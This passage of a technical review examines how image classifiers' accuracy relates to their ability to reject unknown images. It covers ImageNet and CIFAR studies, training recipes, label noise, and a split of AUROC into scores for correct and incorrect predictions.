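- extreme: handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing
- synthetic: NINCO's artificial images, such as plain grey ones

### A rise and then a fall

Among networks less accurate than the standard network (76.19%), the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38, so more accurate networks tended to reject unknown images better. Among networks at or above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.082, and across all the networks it was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, and they found the same shape in each of the four groups of unknown images. The FPR@95 results were consistent with this.

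These coefficients probably understate the pattern. Krumpl and colleagues report even the 0.04 as highly significant, which could not happen with 56 data points, so they must have correlated thousands of results, probably one for each combination of network, detector and test set. Most of the variation among those results comes from the detectors and test sets, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. The pattern is stronger in their published averages for each network. The rank correlation between a network's accuracy and its average AUROC is about 0.7 below 76.19% accuracy and about −0.5 above it.

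Much of the rise comes from adversarially trained networks. As the strength of adversarial training falls to zero, which is ordinary training, accuracy rises steadily from 54.6% to 75.9% and average AUROC from 70.6% to 88.9%. Stronger adversarial training also compresses the gaps between logits, so this series doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs redrawn in the style of paintings had 60.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 84.7%, while an adversarially trained network with 62.9% accuracy reached only 79.9%. How much rejection worsens therefore depends on what made the classifier inaccurate.

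The fall comes largely from recipes meant to maximise accuracy. The ten networks with such recipes averaged 79.7% accuracy and 81.7% AUROC. Their AUROCs were all 2 to 15 points below that of the adversarial series' network at strength zero.

### Six networks with the same accuracy

The clearest evidence in the data is that several networks have almost the same accuracy but very different AUROCs. The table shows six of them, with AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets.

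| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| AutoAugment | 77.5 | 89.5 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 88.1 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| A3 recipe | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4 | 79.0 |

AugMix blends several distorted copies of one photograph, AutoAugment applies distortions chosen by an automatic search, and PixMix blends fractals and similar patterns into the photograph. A3 is one of the ten recipes for higher accuracy. Supervised contrastive learning trains the network to give images of the same class similar features. The six accuracies are within 0.3 points of each other, but the AUROCs span almost 11 points.

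The same thing happens at other levels of accuracy. Two recipes called A1 and A1h produced networks with 80.14% and 80.15% accuracy, but their AUROCs were 84.7% and 75.7%. The network with random filters and a mildly adversarial network had 74.87% and 74.86% accuracy, but their AUROCs were 79.8% and 88.5%. Some of these gaps would shrink with a better choice of detector. Still, a developer who knew only these networks' accuracy could not have predicted which would do well with commonly used detectors.

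Krumpl and colleagues checked whether calibration predicts rejection better than accuracy does. Expected calibration error, the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, had a correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC, and adversarial training accounted for nearly all of that correlation. Still, a very large error does look like a warning sign. A1h had a calibration error of 44%, against 9% for A1. TorchVision 2, the most accurate network, had an error of 41% and the lowest AUROC of any network above 76.19% accuracy.

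### What MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 change

MixUp trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2$$

Mixup overlays one image on another and mixes their labels in the same proportions. With λ = 0.7, the network might be shown one bird with another faintly overlaid and trained to predict "70% Wilson's warbler, 30% hermit thrush". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label in proportion to area. TorchVision 2, a training recipe from the TorchVision image library, combines both with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the network's weights.

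Krumpl and colleagues measured the features just before the final layer in four networks. Compared with the standard network, MixUp made the feature vectors shorter and less varied, and reduced their effective dimensionality. CutMix did the same slightly more strongly, and left more features close to zero. With TorchVision 2, the length and variation of the vectors collapsed, and the share of features near zero rose more than a hundredfold.

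This affects any detector that relies on the size of the features. Shorter feature vectors tend to give smaller logits, so the largest logits of known images overlap more with those of unknown ones. The table shows the effect on the FPR@95 of two detectors. ReAct caps unusually high feature values at a fixed limit before computing a score.

| Network | Accuracy | FPR@95, MLS | FPR@95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
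| Standard | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

Each increase in accuracy made both detectors, ReAct and MLS, worse. ReAct declined more because it relies on a pattern in the standard network's features. Known images produce a nearly constant average level of each feature, while unknown images produce lower but more erratic levels, with spikes that ReAct removes. TorchVision 2 erases much of that pattern, so ReAct goes from much better than MLS to worse. These unknown images were fairly easy to reject, since the standard network accepted fewer than a third of them, and the table does not cover closely related classes.

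Blended labels seem the most likely cause of poor rejection with MixUp and CutMix. AugMix also blends images, but only copies of the same one, so the label is not blended, and its AUROC was the highest of all the networks. RegMixup, which adds MixUp's blends to the ordinary training images instead of replacing them, had 76.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 88.1%, four points above MixUp's. But blended labels can't be the only cause of poor rejection, because supervised contrastive learning does not need them and did worse than MixUp.

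Label smoothing limits the logits in a similar way. With smoothing strength $s$ and $K$ known classes, the training loss on an image is lowest when the right class's logit exceeds each of the others by

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{K(1-s)}{s}\right)$$

For 1,000 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, this gap is 9.1. Training without smoothing has no such target, because a wider gap always lowers the loss. Smoothing therefore pulls easy and difficult known images towards the same gap and removes some of the differences between them.

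It is unclear whether label smoothing hurts rejection, though the formula might suggest that it does. In the 2021 TinyImageNet experiments, a strength of 0.9 with 20 classes gave a target gap of only 1.2, yet AUROC was between 4 and 5 points higher with smoothing. Rejection was worse with TorchVision 2, but it combines smoothing with several other techniques, and Krumpl and colleagues did not test smoothing on its own. The two experiments also differ in the number of classes and the kind of unknown images. Because smoothing can accompany either outcome, a researcher who adds it to raise accuracy needs to measure rejection separately.

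### Pairing networks with detectors

Krumpl and colleagues also used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among the network alone, the detector alone, the type of unknown image alone, and combinations of these. If one detector beat another by five points on every network, the difference would count towards the detector, whereas a lead that reversed on some networks would count towards the pairing of network and detector.

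| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Type of unknown image | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network | 9.7% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Detector | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and type of image | 5.3% |
| Pairing of network and type of image | 3.4% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

Accuracy is a property of the network, so if it helped every detector equally on every type of image, that benefit could explain at most the 9.7% of the variation attributed to the network. That share also includes the effects of everything else that training changes. The pairing of network and detector explains more than twice as much. Its share rises to about a third when Krumpl and colleagues leave out the near group, where every detector performs poorly and the choice between them matters less.

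They also ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE, which rescales the features, came first with an average rank of 5.2, so other detectors often beat it. GRAM, NNGuide, ASH and fDBD were close behind, while MSP was among the lower-ranked. SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best on the standard network, where researchers usually develop detectors, but their results varied widely on other recipes.

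GRAM was steadier, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points lower than on the standard network. It uses statistics of how features occur together at several depths of the network, and these depend less on the features' absolute size. The average AUROC of fDBD, which estimates how far an image lies from the boundaries between classes, was 2.2 points lower. Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors of this kind for networks with heavy regularisation.

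### How far this bears on the 2021 claim

Vaze and colleagues' claim concerns new classes and simple scores, while most of the evidence above comes from averaging 21 detectors over very mixed images. Only the near group tests unknown classes that resemble the known ones, and the networks differed least there. They differed most on digits, clothing and synthetic images, and few people would call rejecting those open-set recognition.

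SSB-Hard, the only test set from the 2021 benchmark, counts for half of the near group, but Krumpl and colleagues give no separate result for it. Results for the near group as a whole rose and fell like those for the other groups. Some of that fall could be an artefact, because known classes appear in about 42% of SSB-Hard's images.

The choice of detector also matters. AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for MSP and for GEN, another score based on softmax probabilities. In the later decline, AUROC fell markedly for SCALE and ReAct, negligibly for GEN and GRAM, and not at all for KLM, which compares an image's softmax output with typical outputs for the known classes. Scores from the softmax output can therefore hold up quite well under the newer training recipes. MLS is less reliable, as its results with MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 show. This weakens part of the 2021 position, which treated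 MLS on a well-trained network as the baseline that other methods had to beat.

The study covers one architecture, apart from a small check with ViT-B/16 transformers trained on the same 1,000 classes. Those transformers were more accurate but no better at detection, and the detectors that reshape features did much worse on them. Krumpl and colleagues present this check as preliminary.

### Training on sample outliers

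Wang and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence, in which the training data changes as well as the recipe. They tested Outlier Exposure, which also trains on a collection of extra images (the outliers). For a known image $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is ordinary training. The second is smallest when the network gives the outlier a probability of $1/K$ for every class. With ten known classes, this pushes the highest probability for an outlier towards 10%, while known images can still approach 100%.

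With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Wang and colleagues used 300,000 varied photographs as training outliers, after removing those that showed classes from CIFAR or two of the test sets. They tested a ResNet-18 against six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and photographs of places. Training with the outliers, a method called Outlier Exposure, raised the average AUROC of MLS from 94.4% to 98.6% but lowered closed-set accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%.

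That success did not carry over even to CIFAR-100. With its 100 classes as the known data, average AUROC was 79.8% without Outlier Exposure and 79.6% with it. Losses of 5 to 8 points on several scene datasets offset gains of about 9 points on house numbers and textures.

On larger images, the method usually worsened open-set rejection. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the four parts of SSB, with outliers from either Places or YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. The table gives AUROC with MLS.

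| Known classes | Unknown classes | Plain training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet | Hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| Birds | Easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Birds | Hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Cars | Easy | 94.0 | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Cars | Hard | 82.2 | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| Aircraft | Easy | 90.7 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| Aircraft | Hard | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |

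Outliers from Places helped a little on ImageNet and hurt everywhere else. Outliers from YFCC15M hurt in all eight tests, by up to 16.5 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how similar the training outliers are to the unknown test images. They measured the distance from each unknown image's features to those of the closest training outliers, and found that AUROC fell as the distance grew. The 300,000 photographs lie close to the small test sets, while neither Places nor YFCC15M covers what the larger tests contain. As a cleaner check, they replaced the 300,000 photographs with YFCC15M for CIFAR-10. AUROC on the six other datasets was still high, at 97.6%, but on CIFAR-10's own held-out classes it fell from 96.3% to 90.4%, below the 92.5% from plain training.

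The explanation makes sense for the lack of improvement, since a bird classifier that learns to be unsure about kitchens and beaches has learned nothing that would help it reject a hooded warbler. It accounts less well for the size of the losses, because irrelevant outliers might be expected to have no effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that biased outliers can harm learning, but they don't show how. They also fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC15M outliers and found no clear relationship between distance and detection. They suspect this is because CLIP had already learned from those same photographs, so treating them as outliers damaged its features.

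### Small datasets and large ones

Wang and colleagues also state that detection improves with accuracy on small datasets, but that the correlation is inverse on large ones. This is striking because two of the three authors, Vaze and Han, also made the 2021 claim. But the statement is a single sentence with no correlation coefficient, and the paper's large-scale experiments compare only a few training methods. The 2021 ImageNet comparison, in which deeper ResNets were both more accurate and better at rejection, is stronger evidence about ordinary classifiers at that scale.

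Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the two findings describe different parts of one curve, with the networks of Wang and colleagues on the falling side. This is possible, but the curve is based on training recipes without outliers and may not apply to Outlier Exposure, which hurts rejection for reasons specific to that method.

The small experiments suggest that the kind of unknown image may matter more than the size of the dataset. When Wang and colleagues added MixUp to the CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but the AUROC of MLS against the six other datasets fell by 7.8. They attribute the fall to MixUp sharing confidence between two classes, which lowers the largest logits. On the four standard OSR benchmarks, where the unknown images show new classes in a similar style, MixUp raised both accuracy and AUROC every time. The gains were only 0.1 to 0.4 points, and chance could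 explain any one of them.

Training length gives a similar contrast, with larger differences. Wang and colleagues trained ARPL + CS with a 100-epoch recipe and a 600-epoch recipe. For the test against other datasets, the longer recipe lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 91.0% but raised the AUROC of MLS from 90.2% to 95.1%. They concluded that the linear relationship for OSR may not hold for OOD detection. Consistent with this, the more accurate recipe also had the higher AUROC on all four of their OSR benchmarks. It was the shorter recipe on the three CIFAR benchmarks and the longer one on TinyImageNet.

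Without outliers in training, accuracy and rejection moved together in all eight of these comparisons on held-out classes, and apart in both comparisons on foreign datasets. This favours limiting the 2021 claim to new classes in a familiar style. Even that narrower claim fails with Outlier Exposure. With YFCC15M outliers, accuracy on the three CIFAR benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.2 points, while AUROC fell by 2.2 to 2.6. On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose by 3.9 points, from 83.4% to 87.3%, while AUROC rose by only 0.1.

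### Pretrained and untrained features at equal accuracy

Pretraining can change which detectors work without changing accuracy. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GradPCA* with pairs of publicly available networks of similar architecture and accuracy. In each pair, one network was pretrained on a large general dataset before training on the known classes, and the other was trained only on the known classes. There was one pair each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The ImageNet pair was BiT-M, which was pretrained, and BiT-S, which was not.

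Seleznova and colleagues divided detectors into two types. Some measure how far an image lies from the region that known images occupy in the network's features, as Mahalanobis distance does. Others detect abnormal behaviour in the network, such as low confidence or odd feature values. Detectors that measure distance tended to excel on pretrained networks. Detectors of abnormal behaviour came closer to the best results on networks without pretraining, and often got worse as the features improved. Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities these detectors depend on.

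Their own detector belongs to the group that measures position. It takes the gradient of the highest logit, a list of how much that logit would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. Gradients for known images cluster along a few directions, roughly one per class. If $g$ is an image's gradient after subtracting the average, and $P$ keeps only the part of it along those directions, the score is

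$$s = \frac{\lVert P g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

A known image should score close to 1, and an unknown one lower, because more of its gradient points in other directions. Dividing by the length of $g$ makes the score independent of the gradient's size, which may help it work across different training recipes. The detector ranked in the top three in nearly every setting.

The matched accuracies make this a better test of pretraining than most, but the result conflicts with some other evidence. On NINCO, ImageNet-21K pretraining cut the FPR@95 of MLS by about 30 points in both the ConvNeXt and the ViT pair. MLS is a confidence score, so under the BiT pattern it should have got worse or at best stayed level. The models in those pairs differed in accuracy by 2 and 5 points, which may have contributed but is hardly enough to explain so large a drop. The network families may respond differently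 to pretraining, so the BiT pattern should not be taken as a rule for all pretrained classifiers.

### The interventions side by side

The table lists changes in percentage points for the experiments with reported figures for both accuracy and rejection. Changes in the ImageNet rows are relative to the ordinary network, at strength zero in the adversarial series. Different groups trained the ImageNet networks, so small differences between them mean little. The CIFAR-10 and OSR rows use MLS, and the OSR figures are averages over the four benchmarks.

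| Change in training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 21 detectors and eight test sets (Krumpl and colleagues)* | | |
| Strongest adversarial training | −21.4 | −18.3 |
| Random spatial filters | −1.0 | −9.1 |
| AugMix | +1.7 | +0.8 |
| MixUp | +1.7 | −4.8 |
| CutMix | +2.7 | −9.3 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | +1.5 | −9.9 |
| TorchVision 2 | +5.0 | −14.6 |
| *ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, six foreign datasets (Wang and colleagues)* | | |
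| MixUp | +0.4 | −7.8 |
| Outlier Exposure, 300,000 photographs | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M | 0.0 | +3.2 |
| Longer training of ARPL + CS | −2.0 | +4.9 |
| *ResNet-18 on the four OSR benchmarks (Wang and colleagues)* | | |
| MixUp | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Outlier Exposure, 300,000 photographs | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Outlier Exposure, YFCC15M | +1.5 | −1.7 |
| Longer training of ARPL + CS | −0.1 | −0.2 |
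| *Small network on TinyImageNet (Vaze and colleagues)* | | |
| Warmup and label smoothing | +1.7 | +4.8 |

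## Separating correct from incorrect answers in the rejection score

Part of the link between accuracy and AUROC comes from how detectors score known images. Many give a known image a lower score when the classifier has misclassified it. A more accurate classifier makes fewer of these errors, so fewer known images score low, and AUROC rises even if the scores of unknown images stay the same.

### Splitting AUROC into two parts

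AUROC is an average over pairs of one known and one unknown image. The classifier labels every known image either correctly or incorrectly, so the pairs fall into two groups with nothing left over. Let $a$ be the closed-set accuracy, $A_{\text{right}}$ the AUROC when the only known images are the correctly classified ones, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC when they are the misclassified ones. Then

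$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

This holds exactly for any one classifier, detector and test set, however the scores are distributed.

The five birds from the start can serve as a check. The known birds scored 9, 7 and 4, the unknown ones scored 5 and 2, and the classifier mislabelled the bird that scored 7. The two correctly labelled birds outscore the unknown bird in three of their four pairs, so $A_{\text{right}}$ is 75%. The mislabelled bird does so in both of its pairs, so $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is 100%. Two thirds of 75% plus one third of 100% is 83%, the same AUROC as before. The first term is 50%, which is also the birds' OSCR. This term always equals OSCR when the whole curve is available, because only correctly labelled images add to OSCR.

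If $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ stay fixed, the gap between them determines how much AUROC rises with accuracy. With a gap of 23 points, each additional point of accuracy adds 0.23 points of AUROC.

Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts on their 56 ResNet-50s. The table shows three of their detectors. KNN scores an image by how close its features are to those of the nearest training images. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages using the identity, and are not results from the study.

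| Detector | $A_{\text{right}}$ | $A_{\text{wrong}}$ | AUROC at 76% accuracy | AUROC at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 85.2 | 86.1 |
| KNN | 89.13 | 83.96 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Four extra points of accuracy raise AUROC by 0.9 points for MSP and 0.2 for KNN, and leave it unchanged for GRAM. Using averages introduces little error. The 56 networks have a mean accuracy of about 74.6%. At that accuracy, the identity gives an AUROC of 87.8% for KNN, and the published figure is 87.9%.

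The 0.9-point gain is useful because the detector rejects fewer known images at a given threshold. But the detector is no better at recognizing novelty, since the hooded warbler gets the same score as before. The calculation also assumes that the images a better classifier newly gets right will score like the other correct ones. Many of them are probably borderline cases with lower scores, which would make the true gain smaller.

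### How much of the TinyImageNet gain is arithmetic

When Vaze and colleagues retrained their plain classifier on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose by 19.9 points and the AUROC of MLS rose by 13.4, or 0.67 points of AUROC per point of accuracy. A slope of 0.23 would have raised AUROC by only 4.6 points. A slope of 0.67 would require a gap of 67 points between $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$. Even if $A_{\text{right}}$ were 100%, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ would have to be 33%, far worse than chance. So $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ must have changed during the retraining.

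The published OSCR and AUROC figures can be used to estimate $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$. OSCR is $a\,A_{\text{right}}$, so dividing it by accuracy gives $A_{\text{right}}$. Subtracting OSCR from the AUROC and dividing by $1-a$ gives $A_{\text{wrong}}$. The results below are approximate because each published figure is an average over five choices of known classes, and because Bisgin and colleagues' objection to OSCR areas applies to them. All rows except the first use MLS.

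| Training | Accuracy | $A_{\text{right}}$ | $A_{\text{wrong}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, MSP | 64.3 | 79.9 | 49.0 |
| Starting point, MLS | 64.3 | 78.8 | 52.9 |
| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7 | 82.8 | 47.1 |
| RandAugment added | 79.8 | 84.3 | 46.0 |
| 600 epochs, restarts and warmup | 82.5 | 85.2 | 46.3 |
| Label smoothing added | 84.2 | 88.2 | 55.1 |

Neither score separated misclassified known images from unknown ones much better than chance. $A_{\text{wrong}}$ stayed within about five points of chance throughout, while $A_{\text{right}}$ rose by more than nine points. The increase in the share of correctly classified images accounts for 5.2 points of the 13.4-point gain in AUROC when weighted by the starting gap between $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$, and 6.6 points when weighted by the final gap. The other 7 to 8 points come from changes in the scores, almost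 entirely on correctly classified images.

The identity can't explain those 7 to 8 points because it doesn't account for why correctly classified known images should stand out better from unknown images after longer training. Greater accuracy could reflect features that also help with rejection, or the new recipe could have changed the scores in some unrelated way. At the label-smoothing step, less than one of the 4.6 points of AUROC came from the larger share of correct answers, which supports the suspicion that smoothing improved rejection mainly by changing the logits.

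### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, used the same split to explain why accuracy and rejection are correlated. They studied label noise (wrong labels in the training data), which is common in practice and gave them classifiers with a wide range of accuracies.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 with its usual 100 classes, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, and Clothing1M, which has product photographs of 14 types of garment. Each dataset has clean labels and at least one set of real, unreliable ones. Crowd workers produced the unreliable CIFAR labels, and an automatic process took the Clothing1M ones from the text around each picture. Between 9% and 40% of the labels in these sets are wrong. For each of the six unreliable sets, the researchers made two artificial versions with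 the same share of errors. One spreads the errors evenly at random, and the other copies the rates at which people confuse particular classes.

With the four clean sets, this gave 22 training sets. They trained a ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a small transformer on each one, with three random starts. They saved every network twice, at its best validation accuracy and at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers. The test labels were always clean. They ran 20 detectors on each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven sets of unknown images: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite pictures, food, shop products and a few ImageNet classes.

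Wrong labels make rejection worse. When only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the median AUROC across all the classifiers fell by more than 5 points. The table compares five detectors with clean labels and with real, unreliable ones. Each figure is optimistic because it is the best result from the 18 networks trained on those labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
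|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| MLS | 91.3 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 83.3 | 72.8 |
| KNN | 93.6 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1 | 86.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 87.1 | 91.0 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

MSP lost 9 to 12 points on each dataset and GRAM lost 2 to 7. On Clothing1M, the detectors that measure distances between features lost nothing.

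### Correlation with accuracy, detector by detector

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC for each detector. The correlation varied widely and was strongest for MSP. It was generally weaker for detectors that use information from earlier in the network. The table below lists the detectors in the order used in the paper's chart, which appears to run from the weakest correlation to the strongest.

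| Correlation with accuracy | Detectors, in order |
|---|---|
| Weakest five | Mahalanobis ensemble (distances at several depths of the network), Mahalanobis, GRAM, RankFeat (removes the strongest component of the features), GradNorm (the size of a gradient) |
| Next five | SHE (similarity to the average features of the predicted class), DICE (keeps only the strongest connections), ASH, ViM, KNN |
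| Next five | Energy (a smoothed version of the maximum logit), TempScale (MSP on rescaled logits), ODIN (rescaled logits and a slightly altered image), MLS, ReAct |
| Strongest five | GEN (how close the probabilities come to certainty), KLM, relative Mahalanobis (Mahalanobis distance minus a distance to the training data as a whole), OpenMax, MSP |

The last two rows contain most of the scores computed from logits or probabilities, including both plain scores in the 2021 paper. Relative Mahalanobis is an exception, since it measures distances between features but is near the top.

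Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain the pattern with the two parts of AUROC. Detectors whose performance falls predictably as classifier accuracy falls have a high $A_{\text{right}}$ and a low $A_{\text{wrong}}$. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, so few images are misclassified that a low $A_{\text{wrong}}$ has little effect on AUROC, but it lowers AUROC more as errors become more common. Suppose a detector has an $A_{\text{right}}$ of 90% and an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ of 50%. Its AUROC is 88% on a classifier with 95% accuracy and 74% on one with 60% accuracy, even though $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are the same in both cases.

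The measurements on misclassified images support this. The median $A_{\text{wrong}}$ for MSP was about 50%, so MSP was typically no better than chance at telling a classifier's mistakes from unknown images. Only GRAM, ViM, Mahalanobis and the Mahalanobis ensemble had medians of at least 60%, and none of the other 16 detectors exceeded 55%. For every detector, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ had little or no correlation with accuracy (below 0.2). A better classifier made fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes were just as hard to tell from unknown images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues conclude that the advice to improve rejection by improving the classifier, which they attribute to the 2021 paper, overlooks this problem.

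The TinyImageNet figures above agree closely. In an unrelated experiment with new classes in a familiar style and no wrong labels, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is also about 50% for both MSP and MLS.

Their explanation is incomplete, and they call the correlation only "partly symptomatic" of the problem. Their correlations pool datasets of very different difficulty, as the 0.95 figure from 2021 did, and pooling alone could strengthen them. Accuracy was also not enough to predict rejection in their experiments. At the same share of wrong labels, the three kinds of noise gave similar accuracy but different AUROC, and uniformly random errors were the most harmful. A plausible reason is that a network can learn which classes people tend to confuse and stay confident about the rest, but it can't predict random errors, so it becomes less confident about everything.

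On misclassified images, GRAM and the Mahalanobis ensemble did best with the ResNet-18, but they were often worse than chance with the other two architectures.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the bird and aircraft parts of SSB. They trained ResNet-50s on half the classes and replaced some training labels at random. All 20 detectors were poor at separating misclassified images from unknown ones. More wrong labels and harder unknown classes both pushed $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and the overall AUROC towards 50%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which Vaze and colleagues had avoided. However, any overlap in classes would probably have made the task easier, so it is unlikely to explain the poor results.

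### The test on 56 ResNet-50s

Krumpl and colleagues asked whether detectors do more than spot misclassified images. If not, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ would stay near 50% however good the network and detector were. Instead, $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ both rose and then fell as accuracy increased, as the overall AUROC did. The rank correlation between $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was 0.87, and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ was about 10 points lower on average. On the standard ResNet-50, all 21 detectors did better than chance on misclassified images.

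The rank correlation of 0.87 is weaker evidence than it looks. It ignores the size of the gap, so it would be the same with a gap of 40 points. Both parts also use the same unknown images, so a test set that is easy to reject raises both. The level of $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is stronger evidence. Even for MSP it was 67.7%, which is poor but well above the 50% in the 2024 study.

A smaller gap does not always mean better rejection. In networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the gap almost disappeared for every detector. Under the identity, the overall AUROC lies between its two parts, so both parts for MixUp must be close to its average of 84.1%, which is lower than the standard network's 89.1%.

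The two studies disagree about how well accuracy predicts rejection. Software is unlikely to be the reason, because Krumpl and colleagues ran their detectors with the version of the OpenOOD library that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had published. The networks differ much more between the studies. The 2024 study used small datasets, and wrong labels lowered the accuracy of some networks by roughly 30 points. At a gap of 40 points, that loss lowers AUROC by 12 points through arithmetic alone. In the 2026 study, the networks at or above the standard accuracy range from 76.2% to 80.9%. At the average gap of 10 points, this range accounts for half a point of AUROC, while the actual averages for these networks differ by 15 points.

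So the 2024 result explains much of the correlation among classifiers that differ greatly in accuracy, at least for scores like MSP. It is little help in choosing between two well-trained networks a few points apart in accuracy, where training has a far larger effect on the scores. The 2026 result shows that detectors on ordinary ImageNet networks respond to more than the classifier's mistakes, but the arithmetic still applies to any detector that scores correct and incorrect answers differently.

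### Failure detection and new classes

Spotting the classifier's own mistakes is a separate task called failure detection. In their supplement, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measure it as the AUROC for separating correctly classified known images from misclassified ones. This is the same quantity as Galil and colleagues' in-distribution ranking. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in 2016 for detecting both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples.

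The tasks can require opposite decisions on the same image. Suppose the bird classifier labels a blurred photograph of a Wilson's warbler as another known species. A detector of new classes should accept the photograph because the species is known, but a failure detector should reject it because the label is wrong, so no single threshold can do both.

A single score could still serve both tasks if it ranked correctly classified images highest, misclassified ones next and unknown ones lowest. The developer would then set two thresholds. In the 2026 study, MSP separated correctly classified images from the rest well, but often failed to separate misclassified images from unknown ones. GRAM mostly ranked known images above unknown ones, but did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones at all.

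Some researchers want to grade the tasks together. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether detectors should be expected to let misclassified images through, citing a 2023 paper in which Jaeger and colleagues called for a rethink of how failure detection is evaluated. The argument for a joint grade is that a wrong label misleads anyone who relies on it, whether the image belongs to an unknown class or a known one. If a classifier labels a bird "Wilson's warbler", it makes little difference to a birdwatcher whether the bird is a hooded warbler, which is not on the classifier's list, or another species that is.

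A joint grade counts a correctly classified image as something to accept and everything else as something to reject. If $w$ is the share of unknown images among those to reject, and $F$ is the failure-detection AUROC, then

$$\text{joint AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-w)\,F$$

The table applies this to the averages from Krumpl and colleagues, with equal numbers of unknown and misclassified images ($w = 0.5$). The column for new classes repeats the figures at 76% accuracy.

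| Detector | Failure detection | New classes | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| KNN | 63.2 | 87.9 | 76.1 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 69.9 |

The joint grade reverses the three methods' ranking on new-class detection. GRAM is the best at detecting new classes and the worst on the joint grade. MSP comes last on new classes, largely because it gives low scores to images that the classifier gets wrong, as a failure detector should. It would lead on the joint grade for any value of $w$, because it has both the highest $A_{\text{right}}$ and the highest $F$.

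The same issue affects the ImageNet part of SSB, where ARPL+ had a higher AUROC than the plain classifier with MLS. When those results are split using the published OSCR figures, the two methods are within 0.3 points of each other on correctly classified images. On misclassified images, ARPL+ leads by about 4 points on the Easy classes and 6 on the Hard ones. ARPL+ therefore gets its higher AUROC by accepting more of the images it has mislabelled, which few users would want.

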